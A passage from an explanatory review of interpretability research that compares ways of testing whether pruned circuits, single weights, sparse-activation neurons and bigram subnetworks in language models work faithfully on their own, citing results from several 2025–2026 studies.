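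Drori considers freezing the scales the right choice in principle, because it stops a circuit from gaining strength through deletions. It suits measuring how much of the full model's answer the circuit accounts for, but it can't test whether the circuit can run alone, since a standalone circuit has no recorded scales to use. A circuit that fails with the old scales may work with new ones, as with Saikumar and Varghese's pruned image classifiers.

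Some of the omitted nodes may have helped keep the signal at its usual size. Drori ranked nodes by how much deleting each one from the full model raised the task loss, and found that every circuit examined lacked most of the top 20. The missing nodes were often active on nearly all inputs, in no recognizable pattern. Drori suspects that they keep activations in their usual range, much as a constant bias would. They cannot all be constant, though, because some mattered under mean ablation, which would leave a constant node unchanged. If they do regulate the signal, the circuit lacks nodes that the full model needs but that play no part in choosing the pronoun.

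### Removing only part of the background

One commenter on Drori's post had generally found smaller circuits when replacing deleted nodes with averages rather than zeros, the opposite of Drori's result, and was curious how models trained without LayerNorm would behave. Another had seen similar failures in other work and blamed deleting everything outside the circuit at once. In a large network, a search can delete important nodes whose effects cancel out.

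For example, suppose node A adds 4 to the logit difference, B subtracts 4 and C adds 2. The full model and a circuit containing only C both have a difference of 2, although A and B each strongly affect the answer. Deleting only A from the full model lowers the difference to −2, which makes the answer wrong.

The commenter therefore proposed deleting subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen either at random or by an adversary. The adversary uses gradient ascent to find the deletions that raise the loss most, but it cannot delete nodes in the circuit itself. In the example, random deletion removes A and keeps B a quarter of the time, while an adversary finds this case every time. A circuit containing only C would fail, so the search would have to add A and B.

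According to the same reply, this also makes frozen normalization unnecessary, because some of the subsets leave most of the background in place. The stream then keeps roughly its usual size, so a circuit can't rely on being enlarged.

An unrestricted adversary can break even faithful circuits by fitting its deletions to the noise in a single prompt, so the commenter's group requires it to use one set of deletions for a whole batch. The standard may still be too strict for some purposes. In the hand-built networks with shared neurons, a circuit could work both alone and in the full network but fail when half of the other circuits remained without their noise suppression. An adversary would search for such a condition, although the network never produces it in normal use.

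*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds this standard into a method for decomposing a model. The method requires every subset of components that includes the important ones to be sufficient for the model's output. Each component is a piece of a weight matrix that reads one direction of the matrix's input and writes one direction of its output. A second network predicts which components matter for each token. During training, an adversary fully or partly removes the components predicted to be unimportant, in the most damaging combination it can find, and the method adjusts the components and predictions until the output withstands these removals.

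*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies its method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The paper's LessWrong announcement reports that the adversary seemed important for finding the pieces that really affect the output, and that this casts some doubt on the subnetworks most other methods find. The method tests a circuit against many backgrounds, including an empty one, so it is more demanding than any single ablation.

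### Single weights and single neurons

Drori's criticism is about pruning, so it leaves open whether the sparse models themselves have specialized parts. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. Instead of extracting circuits, they tested single MLP weights in intact models, including one from Gao and colleagues and two from Drori, one sparse and one dense.

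The researchers first set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is a digit". To score a rule, they turned the weight on only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. A good rule restores at least 75% of the lost performance in the first test and at most 25% in the second, and applies to no more than half of all positions. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a good rule.

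| Model | One test on new text | Reliable across ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two Drori models make the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. The percentages vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the ranking of the models stays the same.

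These results support sparse training, since the weights had identifiable roles on ordinary text with the whole model running. They don't show that a group of such weights could work alone. The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. One weight in the string-closing circuit lowers the chance of a closing mark while a string is still open. A rule based only on the current token scored −0.98 for this weight, and one that could use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. So even a single weight can depend on context that other parts of the model supply.

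In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made activations sparse instead of weights. Each MLP in their five-layer model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active at each position produce output. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", they looked for neurons that keep the probability of "eat" close to its original 98% when all other neurons output zero. Eleven neurons kept 95% of that probability. For 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to reach this level, and the median was 12.

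At any one position, the model uses at most 40 of its 40,960 MLP neurons, so setting the others to zero there changes nothing. This makes small circuits much more plausible than in a dense model. But each circuit only has to reproduce one prediction, the attention heads keep running, and the search removes all other neurons at once. Korznikov and colleagues note that a circuit can even give the answer a higher probability than the full model does, if the removed neurons were on balance suppressing it. The same objection about cancelling effects therefore applies to these circuits.

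### Bigram subnetworks

Chang and Bergen's bigram subnetworks predict the next token from the current one alone. They are candidates for standalone circuits in ordinary dense models because they use no averages or recorded scales from the full model.

The search gives every weight a mask value between 0 and 1. It minimizes the difference between the subnetwork's predictions and the word-pair predictions, plus a penalty on the sum of the mask values, and gradually pushes each value towards 0 or 1. Accuracy stopped improving at roughly 10 million weights, regardless of model size. The much smaller subnetwork with 0.17% of Pythia 1B's weights came close to that accuracy. The largest share of this subnetwork was in the first MLP, so most of its computation doesn't depend on a signal passing intact through many layers.

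Several findings suggest that these weights matter in the full model too. Deleting them made the model repeat a single common word, while deleting equally many random weights from the same matrices had almost no effect. In Pythia 1B, 38% of them also appeared in a subnetwork that Chang and Bergen had trained to imitate the full model, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. The first layer of the full model sharply turns the residual stream away from the current token's embedding and towards the next token's prediction, and the bigram subnetworks reproduced this turn.

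Random subnetworks of the same size left the residual stream almost unchanged from layer to layer, in line with the earlier calculation for heavily masked pre-norm networks. The bigram subnetwork does transform the stream with equally few weights, so the effect depends on which weights remain, not only how many.

The main reason for doubt is again that the search can create the subnetwork it finds. Chang and Bergen kept the trained embeddings of Pythia 1B, replaced all its other weights with random ones, and searched again. The best subnetwork's token-by-token losses correlated at 0.986 with those of the word-pair table, compared with 0.987 in the trained model. When the embeddings were random as well, the correlation was 0.896. Trained embeddings with no other weights reached only 0.628, so the intermediate layers contribute even when their weights are random.

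These comparisons did not penalize size, and searches without that penalty kept about half of all weights, so they don't show whether a random network with trained embeddings also contains a subnetwork as small as 0.17%. If it did, the small subnetwork's success would be weak evidence about what Pythia learned in training. The deletion results would still hold, but they test whether the full model needs the subnetwork. Chang and Bergen do not claim that the full model makes hidden word-pair predictions before reaching its final answer.

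They suggest using the bigram subnetwork as a base and adding other circuits to it. If an added circuit changes the word-pair predictions in the expected way, it does so without help from unexplained parts of the network. The base would also give later layers an input closer to their usual one, at least in direction, than an empty network does. For a task that depends on earlier words, this would be a fairer test than running the circuit alone, but it would still need a comparison with masks found in untrained networks.
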